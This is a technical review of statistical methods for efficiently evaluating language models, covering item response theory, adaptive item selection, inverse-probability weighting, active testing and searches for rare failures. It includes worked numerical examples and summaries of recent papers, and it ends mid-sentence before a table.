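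Suppose the current estimate of θ is 1, and the evaluator can run an easy item (b = −2, a = 1.5) or a hard one (b = 1.2, a = 1).

- **Easy item:** P = 0.989, so I = 2.25 × 0.989 × 0.011 = 0.024.
- **Hard item:** P = 0.450, so I = 1 × 0.450 × 0.550 = 0.248.

The hard item is ten times as informative as the easy one, although the easy one discriminates better. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 45 items like the hard one or about 450 like the easy one. For a weak model with θ = −2, the easy item is more informative, with an information value of 0.56 compared with 0.04 for the hard one.

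Computerized adaptive testing repeats this choice after every answer. If abilities have a standard normal prior and the first item has b = 0 and a = 1, a pass moves the estimate to 0.40 and a failure moves it to −0.40. The evaluator then picks the item with the most information at the new estimate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this procedure to safety benchmarks.

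### Following a model through training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to models during pretraining, when a developer may test dozens of saved versions, or checkpoints, of the same model. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using answers from 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

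One comparison measured whether a score on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark for the same capability. A second measured how much the score jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to the total change over training. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
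| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, about three-quarters of the improvement in predicted rank comes from reporting ability instead of accuracy, while most of the reduction in variation comes from the choice of items.

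The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of adapting, because the adaptive rule also favours items with high discrimination, which a fixed list could do too. Metabench is a more informative comparison because it is a fixed selection that also uses item response theory. With about 143 items per benchmark, rank error was 8.7 for metabench and 8.6 for adaptive testing, but variation was 17.9 for metabench and 5.5 for adaptive testing. So a good fixed list may be enough for ranking models, but adapting makes it much easier to see whether training is still helping.

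Selecting questions with high discrimination also filters out mislabelled ones. When the answer key is wrong, ability usually no longer predicts passing, so the fitted discrimination is low. Among 100 questions selected from MMLU, an average of 0.75 were mislabelled with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

The method is weakest for models better than all those used to fit it. Hofmann and colleagues explain that every item no earlier model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches those items, and their fitted difficulties don't distinguish hard items from nearly impossible ones. This is a serious limit for frontier evaluations, where the target is often stronger than any model in the score matrix. The two-parameter model also describes each target with a single ability, so it can't represent an unusual weakness in one topic. Hofmann and colleagues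 tried describing each target with several abilities, but this gave worse results.

### Learning which prompt to run next

Item response theory reduces each prompt to two numbers. Active Evaluation Acquisition, by Li and colleagues, instead uses a neural process, a neural network that works like a Gaussian process but learns from data how prompts are related. It takes the embeddings and scores of the prompts already run, summarises the target model in a hidden vector z, and predicts the remaining scores. In each training step, the network predicted part of an earlier model's scores from another part chosen at random.

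Their information-gain policy chooses the prompt i with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about z:

H(z | answers so far) − expected H(z | answers so far and the score on i).

The researchers estimate the second term by sampling possible scores for each candidate. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each choice by how much it improved predictions on the unrun prompts. This training therefore optimizes prediction accuracy directly, at least on earlier models whose full scores are available.

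Choosing prompts by information gain did worse overall than the policies in the main comparison, which included random choice and the learned policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to a failure to explore the pool. One possible reason is that the network was trained on random sets of prompts, while a greedy rule soon builds unusual sets, for which the network's uncertainty estimates may be badly wrong.

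The table gives the errors in percentage points for random choice and the learned policy.

| Benchmark | Prompts run | Random, plain average | Random, with predictions | Learned policy, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

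Predicting the missing scores lowers the average error across the five benchmarks from 4.2 to 2.7 points, and the learned policy lowers it further to 1.9. As with ProEval, most of the improvement comes from the estimator.

Not all of the remaining gain comes from adapting, either. On MMLU, a fixed list that took one prompt from each cluster of similarly scored prompts had an error of 1.4 points, close to the learned policy's 1.3. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best fixed list, from tinyBenchmarks, had an error of 2.2 points against the learned policy's 1.8, so adapting may have helped more there. The learned policy also needs many earlier scores. Li and colleagues trained it on scores from 1,000 models for these two benchmarks, though from only 23 for HELM-Lite.

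The policy still beat the alternatives when the earlier models came from different organisations than the targets, but it needed more runs to reach the same accuracy. On HELM-Lite, the researchers trained it on proprietary models such as GPT-4 and tested it on open ones such as Llama. The fixed lists chosen from earlier scores did poorly in this test, which suggests that adapting is more useful when the target is unlike the earlier models.

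### Finding the best model

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where an evaluator wants only to identify the best model for a task. All the candidates have already answered every prompt, and the expensive step is getting reference answers from a human expert. The paper's method, Select-LLM, chooses which prompts the expert should answer.

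Every candidate model starts with the same probability of being the best. When a reference answer r arrives, Select-LLM multiplies each model's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between r and that model's answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly each answer counts. If τ is 0.5, a model that matches the reference fully (s = 1) gains a factor of 7.4 over one that doesn't match at all (s = 0).

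Computing the exact information gain would require a sum over every possible reference answer. Durmazkeser and colleagues approximate it and arrive at a simple rule, which is to choose the prompt that minimises

Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(answer of j, answer of k),

where pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best. The sum is small when the leading candidates give different answers.

Suppose there are three candidate models. On the first prompt, models 1 and 2 agree and model 3 differs. On the second, models 1 and 3 agree and model 2 differs. At the start, both prompts have a sum of 0.56. If earlier answers have moved the models' probabilities to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the sums become 0.82 for the first prompt and 0.51 for the second. The evaluator should choose the second prompt, because it separates the two most probable models.

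In tests with 156 models, Select-LLM needed fewer reference answers than the strongest baseline on all 23 datasets, and up to 81.8% fewer to find the best model. The baselines included random choice and four adaptive methods that Durmazkeser and colleagues adapted from other settings. The 81.8% figure is the best of 23 results, so a typical evaluator should expect a smaller saving. More importantly, the method doesn't reduce the cost of running the models, which is the main expense for long agent tasks.

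Sometimes the goal is to rank all the agents. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm choose a task and two agents to compare in each round. They found Elo, the rating system from chess, consistently reliable, even though their batch version of it picks tasks and agents uniformly at random. On data from Atari games, a newer way of combining the results did significantly better than Elo. This suggests that, for rankings too, how scores are turned into a conclusion can matter as much as what is run.

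### Re-selecting examples while improving an instruction

When an evaluator uses prompts to search for a better instruction, the best examples change as the instructions improve. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Select Smarter, Not More*, treat each instruction as an examinee and each example as a test item. Their method, POES, uses a one-parameter model in which the chance of success depends only on the instruction's ability minus the example's difficulty. It values an example by how differently the two leading instructions are likely to perform on it, using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the two have similar abilities, this is approximately

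(difference in ability)² × Fisher information at their midpoint.

If the two leaders have abilities of 1.0 and 0.6, an example with difficulty 0.8 has a value of 0.040, compared with 0.009 for an easy example with difficulty −2.

POES adds a facility-location term so that the examples don't all come from one narrow topic. The sum of the two terms is submodular in each round, so selecting a new set greedily has the 63% guarantee. But if the whole set changed every round, an instruction might score 0.9 on one set and 0.6 on the next without getting any worse, which would mislead the search. POES therefore starts from the previous set and swaps at most three to five examples per round, and only when a swap raises the combined value by more than a threshold. It also uses random examples for the first few rounds, until its estimates of difficulty become informative.

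Ma and colleagues tested POES on 36 tasks with 20 examples per round. The final instructions were on average 6.2 percentage points more accurate than those from the best competing method, although POES ranked first on only 14 of the tasks. On a wider set of tests with Llama-3.1-8B and one search method, POES averaged 83.2%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed random set and 70.8% for SESS, the fixed selection method from Nian and colleagues. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the averages were 83.5%, 78.0% and 78.3%, respectively.

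### When to stop and what to pay for

An adaptive evaluator can also use the answers so far to decide how many prompts to run. In 1955, Dennis Lindley proposed repeatedly running the experiment with the largest expected information gain until the total information gained reaches a preset amount. Hofmann and colleagues stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on the HellaSwag benchmark, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any single budget would have been too large at some checkpoints or too small at others.

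The UK AI Security Institute's tool, optstop, decides when to stop sampling but doesn't choose prompts by their information. It is designed for evaluations that repeat each task several times. It tracks a credible interval, the range likely to contain the true score, for each task and each group of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Because optstop needs no earlier estimates of difficulty, it works on new benchmarks, but the tasks must run in random order so that early results are representative.

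The number of runs a task needs varies widely with its success rate. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, a task with a 50% success rate needs about 96 runs, while one with a 95% success rate needs about 19. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the score estimates. AISI notes that the savings would be smaller if the original plan had fewer runs.

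The rule about an unchanging interval needs more caution than the rule about precision. With independent runs, the interval narrows by only about 5% between run 100 and run 110, but continuing to 400 runs would halve it, so a stable interval doesn't prove that further runs would be useless. Stopping early is also risky when successes are very rare, because the first runs will probably contain none, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

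Cost can also affect which test comes next. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, deal with robots, where changing the task may mean rearranging a room. They choose the robot policy (the control program under test) and the task with the largest

expected information gain / (λ × switching cost + 1),

where λ sets how much the cost matters. Suppose another trial on the current task would give 0.2 nats, while a new task would give 0.5 nats at a switching cost of 3. With λ = 1, the new task's value is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the evaluator stays with the current task. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.5/1.6 = 0.31, so the evaluator switches.

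The same rule could suit evaluations of AI agents whose tasks need elaborate software environments. But it leaves out the cost of running each trial, so a one-minute task and a one-hour task in the same environment count as equally expensive. An evaluator who pays for model time should add that cost to the denominator.

### The price of adapting

Adapting takes time because each choice has to wait for the previous answer. If an agent task takes 30 minutes, running 100 tasks in sequence takes 50 hours, while a fixed list can run in parallel and finish in 30 minutes with enough machines. Batches are a reasonable compromise, since five parallel batches of 20 take two and a half hours and give the evaluator four chances to choose the next tasks based on earlier answers.

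Adaptive testing also makes models harder to compare, because they take different tests. Each model mostly gets items it has about an even chance of passing, so a strong model and a weak one may both pass half of theirs. The evaluator has to compare their estimated abilities, or use those abilities to predict each model's accuracy on the whole pool. Both methods depend on the estimated item difficulties. If the difficulty estimates for the hard items are all 0.3 too high, a strong model tested on them will seem about 0.3 more able than it is, while a weak model tested on easy items will be unaffected.

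Separate tests also make the difference between two models' scores less precise than shared prompts would. An evaluator can keep some of this precision by giving every model the same randomly chosen core of prompts and adapting only the rest. The evaluator can also check the difficulty estimates by comparing each model's actual pass rate on the core with the rate expected from its estimated ability.

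## Are selected prompts more trustworthy than a random sample?

Selected prompts are less trustworthy than a random sample if the evaluator simply averages their scores, because selection favours prompts that aren't typical of the pool. The evaluator can correct for this by predicting the scores on the unrun prompts, or by drawing prompts at random with known, unequal probabilities and weighting their scores accordingly. Prediction works well when the target model resembles earlier models but can fail badly when it is much stronger. Weighting stays unbiased in either case, but it does little to reduce the number of prompts needed unless the evaluator can guess in advance where the target will fail.

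### Why the plain average is biased

Suppose a pool has 800 routine prompts and 200 tricky ones. The target model fails 5% of the routine prompts and half of the tricky ones, so its true failure rate is 14%. A selector that favors prompts with uncertain scores might use half of a 100-prompt budget on tricky prompts. The expected unweighted average failure rate is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%, nearly twice the true rate. Selecting 200 prompts with the same split narrows the usual error bar but leaves the expected average at 27.5%.

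Ling and colleagues found this kind of persistent error on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Random sampling had an average error of 8.3 points with 2% of the questions and 1.2 points with half of them. Anchor Points had a lower error than random sampling with 2% of the questions, at 7.2 points, but a higher one with half, at 2.4 points. SparseEval, another selection method, had an error of 9.2 points with 2% of the questions and 9.5 points with half when it used a neural network for its predictions.

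### Predicting the scores that are missing

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways to estimate a full benchmark score from 50 prompts. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete scores for at least 84 models. The first test used a random three-quarters of the models as the earlier models and the rest as targets. The second used the lower-scoring half as the earlier models and the top 30% as targets. The table gives average errors in percentage points for six of the methods.

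| Method | Prompts | Targets like the earlier models | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Random | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression | Random | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression | Best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | Clustering | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| TinyBenchmarks | Clustering and item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | Random | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the first test, running random prompts and fitting a regression to the earlier models' scores beat the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. On average it also beat every method that chose prompts by clustering or optimisation. Only the search through 10,000 random sets did better, by a small margin.

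In the second test, the regression's error was three times that of the plain average. The regression was fitted only to weak models, so it probably pulled the estimates for strong models down towards the weak models' level. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is closer to real use, since developers mostly evaluate models they expect to be better than the old ones. But the test is a severe version of that situation, because developers usually have scores from models just below the new one, and this test left out the fifth of the models ranked between the weak and strong groups.

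AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the plain average in both tests. It uses predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = sample average + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for unrun prompts − average prediction for run prompts).

Suppose the target passes 80% of 50 random prompts from a pool of 1,000. A regression on the earlier models' scores predicts 84% for those 50 prompts and 79% for the other 950. By these predictions, the sample is 5 points easier than the rest of the pool, so the estimate drops to 80 − 0.95 × 5 = 75.25%. If every prediction were 10 points too high, both averages would be too high by the same amount and the estimate would stay the same.

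For stronger targets, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its error was only about 13% lower. Predictions with a correlation of 0.5 with the actual scores would give roughly this improvement, because the variance falls by about the square of the correlation. Very poor predictions can add noise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a similar correction, and in its deforestation analysis a weak predictor raised the number of labels needed for a statistically significant result from 35 to 40.

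In Zhang and colleagues' results, three methods using 50 prompts beat a plain average over 100 random prompts when the targets were like the earlier models, with average errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points against 3.3. This contradicts the paper, in which they also write that no method beats a plain average over twice as many random prompts. But doubling the budget still achieves most of the same gain and requires no earlier scores.

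Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested whether better selection could beat these random baselines. Their greedy method first picks the question whose scores have the most mutual information with the overall benchmark score. After that, it picks the question with the highest ratio of

mutual information with the overall score / average mutual information with the questions already chosen.

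A question with 0.2 nats of information about the overall score and an average overlap of 0.05 has a ratio of 4, so it ranks above one with 0.3 nats and an overlap of 0.2, whose ratio is 1.5. A regression that also accounts for pairs of questions then predicts the overall score. With 30 or more earlier models, this combination had smaller errors than both random prompts with regression and the search through 10,000 sets. It did poorly with very few earlier models. When the targets were unlike the earlier models, the plain random average again beat everything except AIPW.

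Selection seems to overfit to the earlier models more than to the questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested whether small selected subsets could predict how models compare on questions the selector had never seen. Subsets chosen from a whole benchmark did almost as well on the new questions as on the original ones, and subsets chosen within a single subtask did slightly worse. Generalizing to new models is harder, as Smola also found when he predicted their scores from selected benchmarks.

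### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting keeps the random draw but makes it unequal. If the evaluator draws prompt x with probability q(x), its score gets the weight 1/[N × q(x)], which is the uniform probability divided by the actual one. In the pool with 200 tricky prompts, a selector that makes half of its draws from them draws each one 2.5 times as often as uniform sampling would, so each tricky score gets a weight of 0.4. Each routine score gets 1.6. The expected weighted average is

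0.5 × 50% × 0.4 + 0.5 × 5% × 1.6 = 10% + 4% = 14%,

which is the true failure rate. With 100 draws the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for uniform draws. (Both figures ignore the finite-population correction.)

The weights remove the bias even if the evaluator's guess about the tricky prompts is wrong, but the standard error can then be larger than that of a uniform sample. Suppose the failure rate is actually 5% on the 200 "tricky" prompts and 16.25% on the other 800. The overall rate is still 14%, and so is the expected estimate. But most failures now have a weight of 1.6, and the standard error rises to 4.4 points.

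These simple weights assume that the evaluator may draw the same prompt twice. Without repeats, each draw changes the probabilities for the next one. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derived weights for this case in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) and called the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. For the m-th of M draws from a pool of N, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

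where q is the probability with which the evaluator drew that prompt from those remaining. There are N − m + 1 prompts left at that point, so the fraction inside the brackets is again the uniform probability divided by the actual one. If the two are equal, the weight is 1 and LURE is the plain average.

We can check this on a pool of three prompts, where the target fails A and passes B and C. The true failure rate is 33.3%. The evaluator draws two prompts without replacement, and A is twice as likely to be drawn as either of the others. If A comes first, its probability is 1/2 and its weight is 1 + ½ × [1/(3 × ½) − 1] = 0.83. If it comes second, its probability is 2/3 and its weight is 1/(2 × 2/3) = 0.75.

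| Outcome | Probability | Plain average | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn first | 1/2 | 50% | 41.7% |
| A drawn second | 1/3 | 50% | 37.5% |
| A not drawn | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected estimate | | 41.7% | 33.3% |

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains that the best probabilities for drawing prompts are proportional to the size of each prompt's error score. For right-or-wrong scores, this means drawing only prompts that the target fails. The evaluator can't know in advance which prompts those are, so in practice a second model has to guess them.

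### Active testing of language models

Active testing combines such guesses with LURE. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cases where the expensive step is getting a correct label from a person. The guesses come from a surrogate, a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and predicts the label of every input in the pool. The evaluator is more likely to draw an input when the surrogate's prediction differs from the target's. The surrogate makes its predictions only once, so the extra computation is small.

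The researchers tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification datasets, using up to 400 labels. Active testing lowered the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Because the squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to its size, active testing needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

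These tests used log loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives the correct label. Log loss varies far more between inputs than right-or-wrong scores do, so selecting inputs may help less when the evaluator wants to measure accuracy. The standard version also needs the target model's predictions for the whole pool, so it saves labels but not model runs. For evaluators who already have the labels and want to save runs, Berrada and colleagues chose inputs by the surrogate's own loss. This beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

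Wrong labels can ruin the estimate. If the surrogate and the target confidently agree on the right answer but the label is wrong, the input has a small chance of selection and a very large loss. If the input is a tenth as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling, its loss gets about ten times the weight when it is selected. This happened with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a similar target. Of the 45 inputs with the highest losses, 75% had wrong labels. The problem disappeared after the researchers removed the 136 inputs with a loss above 3, about two-thirds of which had wrong labels.

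They also compared LURE with an estimate based only on the surrogate's predictions, which was usually much worse. This was a weak test of prediction because the surrogate never learned from the new labels, so its estimate never changed.

### Approximate Neyman allocation

Active testing has had less success when models write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE to such tasks in two ways, but neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to LURE's weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about prompts that the target finds hard.

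Their alternative is to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a simple random sample within each. The estimate weights each group's average by the group's share of the pool, so it is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. Neyman allocation sets the number of runs in a group in proportion to

number of prompts in the group × standard deviation of their scores.

In the example with 800 routine and 200 tricky prompts, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.50, so 100 runs split into 64 routine and 36 tricky, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Splitting the runs 80 to 20, in proportion to group size, gives 3.0 points, and ignoring the groups gives 3.5 points.

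The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations beforehand, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from a surrogate that answers every prompt ten times. They put prompts whose ten answers all mean the same thing in one group and divide the rest into four groups by how much the answers vary. For each group, they use √[p(1 − p)] + 0.75 in place of the standard deviation, where p is the share of a prompt's ten answers that agree with the most common one, averaged over the group. Adding 0.75 limits how strongly the allocation favors uncertain prompts, so a prompt in the least certain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the most certain group.

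The table gives the number of labels needed for the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Random sample | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so the surrogate must produce about 120,000 answers to save 74 labels. That is worthwhile only if the labels come from experts or each run of the target is very expensive. Roughly the same prompts must also be hard for the surrogate and the target, and the experiments covered only questions with answers that software can check. The measurements are also noisy. With 100 labels on MMLU-Redux, the approximate method had a lower error than allocation by the true standard deviations, which should have the lowest error possible.

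### Factorized Active Querying

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which combines prediction with weighting. FAQ describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, called factors, learned from earlier scores. The better a model's factors match a question's, the higher the predicted chance of a correct answer. A new model starts with the average factors of the earlier models, and FAQ updates the new model's factors after every answer.

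Each draw produces its own estimate of the target's accuracy:

average prediction over the pool + (actual score − predicted score)/(N × q).

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from each draw. Suppose the average prediction is 80%, and the evaluator draws a question at half the uniform rate with a predicted 90% chance of passing. A pass gives 0.8 + 0.1/0.5 = 1.0, and a failure gives 0.8 − 0.9/0.5 = −1.0. Either estimate is useless by itself, but if the 90% is right, the average over many such draws is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.8. If the predictions are wrong, the second term corrects the error on average, because FAQ fixes its predictions and sampling probabilities before each draw.

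FAQ uses a variance-reduction criterion like the ones above, but it converts the values into probabilities and draws questions at random instead of always taking the one with the highest value. Early on, it favours questions that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average score, and later it shifts towards questions whose predicted chance of a correct answer is near 50%. By default, it spreads 5% of the probability evenly over the pool, so no score can get a weight above 20.

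Wu and colleagues used scores from about 4,400 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, treating the older half as the earlier models and the newer half as targets. They tested two collections of 12,000 and 9,500 questions, with budgets between 2.5% and 25%. When the earlier models' scores were complete, a uniform sample would need four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's intervals. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whether the targets were newer or older, weak or strong.

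The comparison with uniform sampling may overstate FAQ's advantage. In Wu and colleagues' uniform baseline, each question enters the sample independently, and the estimate is the number of passes divided by the planned sample size. Because the actual sample size varies, this estimate is noisier than an ordinary average. Its variance is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − accuracy), or 1.7 for a model with 40% accuracy. If the published gains use this baseline, a fivefold gain at that accuracy is only a threefold gain over an ordinary random sample. A safer comparison is with the other methods, some of which use each question's average score among earlier models. FAQ was 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best of them.

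The gain depends on the earlier scores. With only 0.1% of them available, FAQ had a small advantage over the other methods at most budgets and none at the two largest. For GPQA, the researchers also tried using no earlier scores, instead transferring the factors from similar questions in MMLU-Pro. The gain over uniform sampling was then at most 1.32. A weak baseline could explain all of that gain, since the factor above is 1.33 at 25% accuracy, the expected score from guessing on four-option questions.

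The guarantee for the intervals holds only as the number of runs grows large. A simple bound that holds at any size would give an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points after 1,200 runs. The good coverage in the experiments therefore matters more than the theorem. But the smallest budget in those experiments was about 240 questions, so they don't show whether the intervals would be reliable with the 7 to 20 runs that ProEval used.

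### What a fixed greedy list gives up

Greedy selection gives every prompt a selection probability of either 1 or 0. No weight can correct for a probability of 0, so failures among the omitted prompts can affect the estimate only through the model's predictions. Repeating the selection gives the same list, so there is no sampling variation from which to calculate an error bar, and the stated uncertainty comes entirely from the kernel. Even ProEval's unbiasedness theorem averages over possible sets of earlier models, not over draws of prompts.

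One solution is to split the budget. Suppose the evaluator runs 60 greedy picks from a pool of 1,000 and then 40 random prompts from the other 940. An unbiased estimate is

0.06 × average of the greedy picks + 0.94 × average of the random prompts.

This holds for any greedy list, and the random prompts provide an error bar. But if the target passes 80% of the other 940 prompts, the standard error is 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 for 100 random prompts. The evaluator can reduce the error by using the greedy scores to predict scores on the other prompts, then correcting the predictions with the random prompts. Getting back to 3.8 points would require a correlation of about 0.76 between predicted and actual scores. AIPW's results suggest correlations of roughly 0.7 for targets like the earlier models and 0.5 for stronger ones, so a split like this will often estimate the average less precisely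 than a random sample would. It makes more sense when the greedy picks also serve another purpose, such as predicting scores on individual prompts.

The other solution is to draw every prompt at random, with higher probabilities for those that score highest on the criterion, as FAQ does. Every run then contributes to both the predictions and the error bar. Making some of the draws uniform protects against a bad criterion. In the example with 200 tricky prompts, making half of the draws uniform lowers the standard error from 4.4 to 3.8 points when the evaluator is wrong about which prompts are tricky, and raises it by less than 0.1 points when the evaluator is right.

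## Does the approach work for safety tests and rare failures?

Selecting prompts by information can find common failures faster than random choice, and it can shorten safety benchmarks that evaluators use to rank models. There is little evidence that it finds very rare failures. A model can pass every selected prompt and still fail on a small set of inputs that those prompts don't cover.

Safety evaluators often care less about the average score than about whether a model ever fails, on which prompts, and how often. If a model answers 99.9% of requests safely, an estimate within one percentage point, ProEval's target, is too coarse to measure the failure rate, because the error could be ten times that rate.

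### How many prompts does it take to see one failure?

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If n random prompts all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100 passes rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Measuring a rate takes even more prompts. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its value requires about 15,000.

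Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

Smoothness would help only to a limited extent. Suppose a huge pool consists of 1,000 equal clusters of similar prompts, and the model fails every prompt in one cluster and passes all the others. Running one prompt from each of 950 clusters gives a 95% chance of finding the failure. So even perfect knowledge of which prompts behave alike saves only about two-thirds of the runs that random sampling would need.

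Larger savings are possible if severity scores start to rise near failures. Suppose the failures fill a disc covering one-thousandth of a two-dimensional map of prompts, and scores are raised within three times the disc's radius of its centre. This larger zone has nine times the disc's area, so about 332 random prompts give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The evaluator can then follow the rising scores inwards to the failures. This doesn't work if prompts are scored only as safe or unsafe, because those scores don't change until the search reaches the disc.

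An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can also use fewer runs. If the overall failure rate is 0.1% and half of all failures lie in a known 1% of the pool, the failure rate in that part is 5%, and 59 random prompts from it give about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

### ProEval's search for failures

ProEval's failure search tries to learn where that part of the pool is. Let μ(x) be the posterior mean of the severity score on prompt x, v(x) its posterior variance and λ the threshold for a failure. The search considers only prompts with

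μ(x) + β √v(x) ≥ λ,

and runs the one with the largest v(x). The setting β controls how much evidence of failure a prompt needs before the search considers it.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and three prompts remain. Prompt A's predicted severity has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.02, B's has 0.55 and 0.10, and C's has 0.20 and 0.20. With β = 0, a prompt qualifies if its chance of failure is at least 50%, so A and B qualify and the search runs B, the more uncertain of the two. With β = −1, only A qualifies. With β = 1, all three qualify and the search runs C, which will probably pass but is the most uncertain. A failure raises the predicted severity of similar prompts, so they become more likely to qualify.

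Huang and colleagues tested the search on StrategyQA and GSM8K, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. They did 10 runs of 100 evaluations each. Both datasets contain reasoning questions, so a failure is a wrong answer rather than an unsafe one. The table compares random choice with the search using raw text embeddings.

| Measure | StrategyQA, random | StrategyQA, search | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, search |
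|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that failed | 17.3% | 48.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Evaluations until the first failure | 9.3 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Diversity of embeddings (highest = 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Evenness across topics | 68% | 72% | 67% | 76% |

The search found about three to four times as many failures as random choice did. Its failures covered topics slightly more evenly, but their texts were more alike. The search's averages are all whole numbers, which suggests that it chose the same questions in all ten runs, so each column may contain only one independent result.

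Raw embeddings did badly at estimating average scores but worked well here. This may be because the search only has to rank prompts by risk, so it can succeed even if its predictions are all too high or too low.

Failure rates of 7% and 17% are far from rare. If the search raised a 1-in-1,000 failure rate by the same factor as on GSM8K, the evaluator would still need about 700 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. That factor is optimistic, because the search learns from failures and may not find any for a long time when the failure rate is very low.

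ProEval can also give likely failures to another model, Gemini 3 Pro, and ask it to write harder questions of the same kind. On GSM8K-style problems, the target model failed 27.7% of the new questions, compared with 6.3% when the examples were random. On StrategyQA-style questions, the failure rate was 40.3% with likely failures as examples, 22.3% with random examples, and 30.3% with none. A version that also requires varied topics reached only 26.0% on StrategyQA-style questions when it used raw embeddings, so the claim that ProEval's methods "consistently outperform" writing questions without examples has at least one exception.

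Using Bayesian optimisation to find unsafe replies with few queries goes back at least to a 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite.

### Shortening safety benchmarks

Item response theory is used for a more modest purpose, reproducing the results of an existing safety benchmark with fewer items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers six benchmarks. For four of them, the researchers took scores for 77 to 82 models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, and for the other two they ran 29 models themselves. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the item parameters to the rest, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark.

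The table gives the smallest test at which the average rank correlation reached 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

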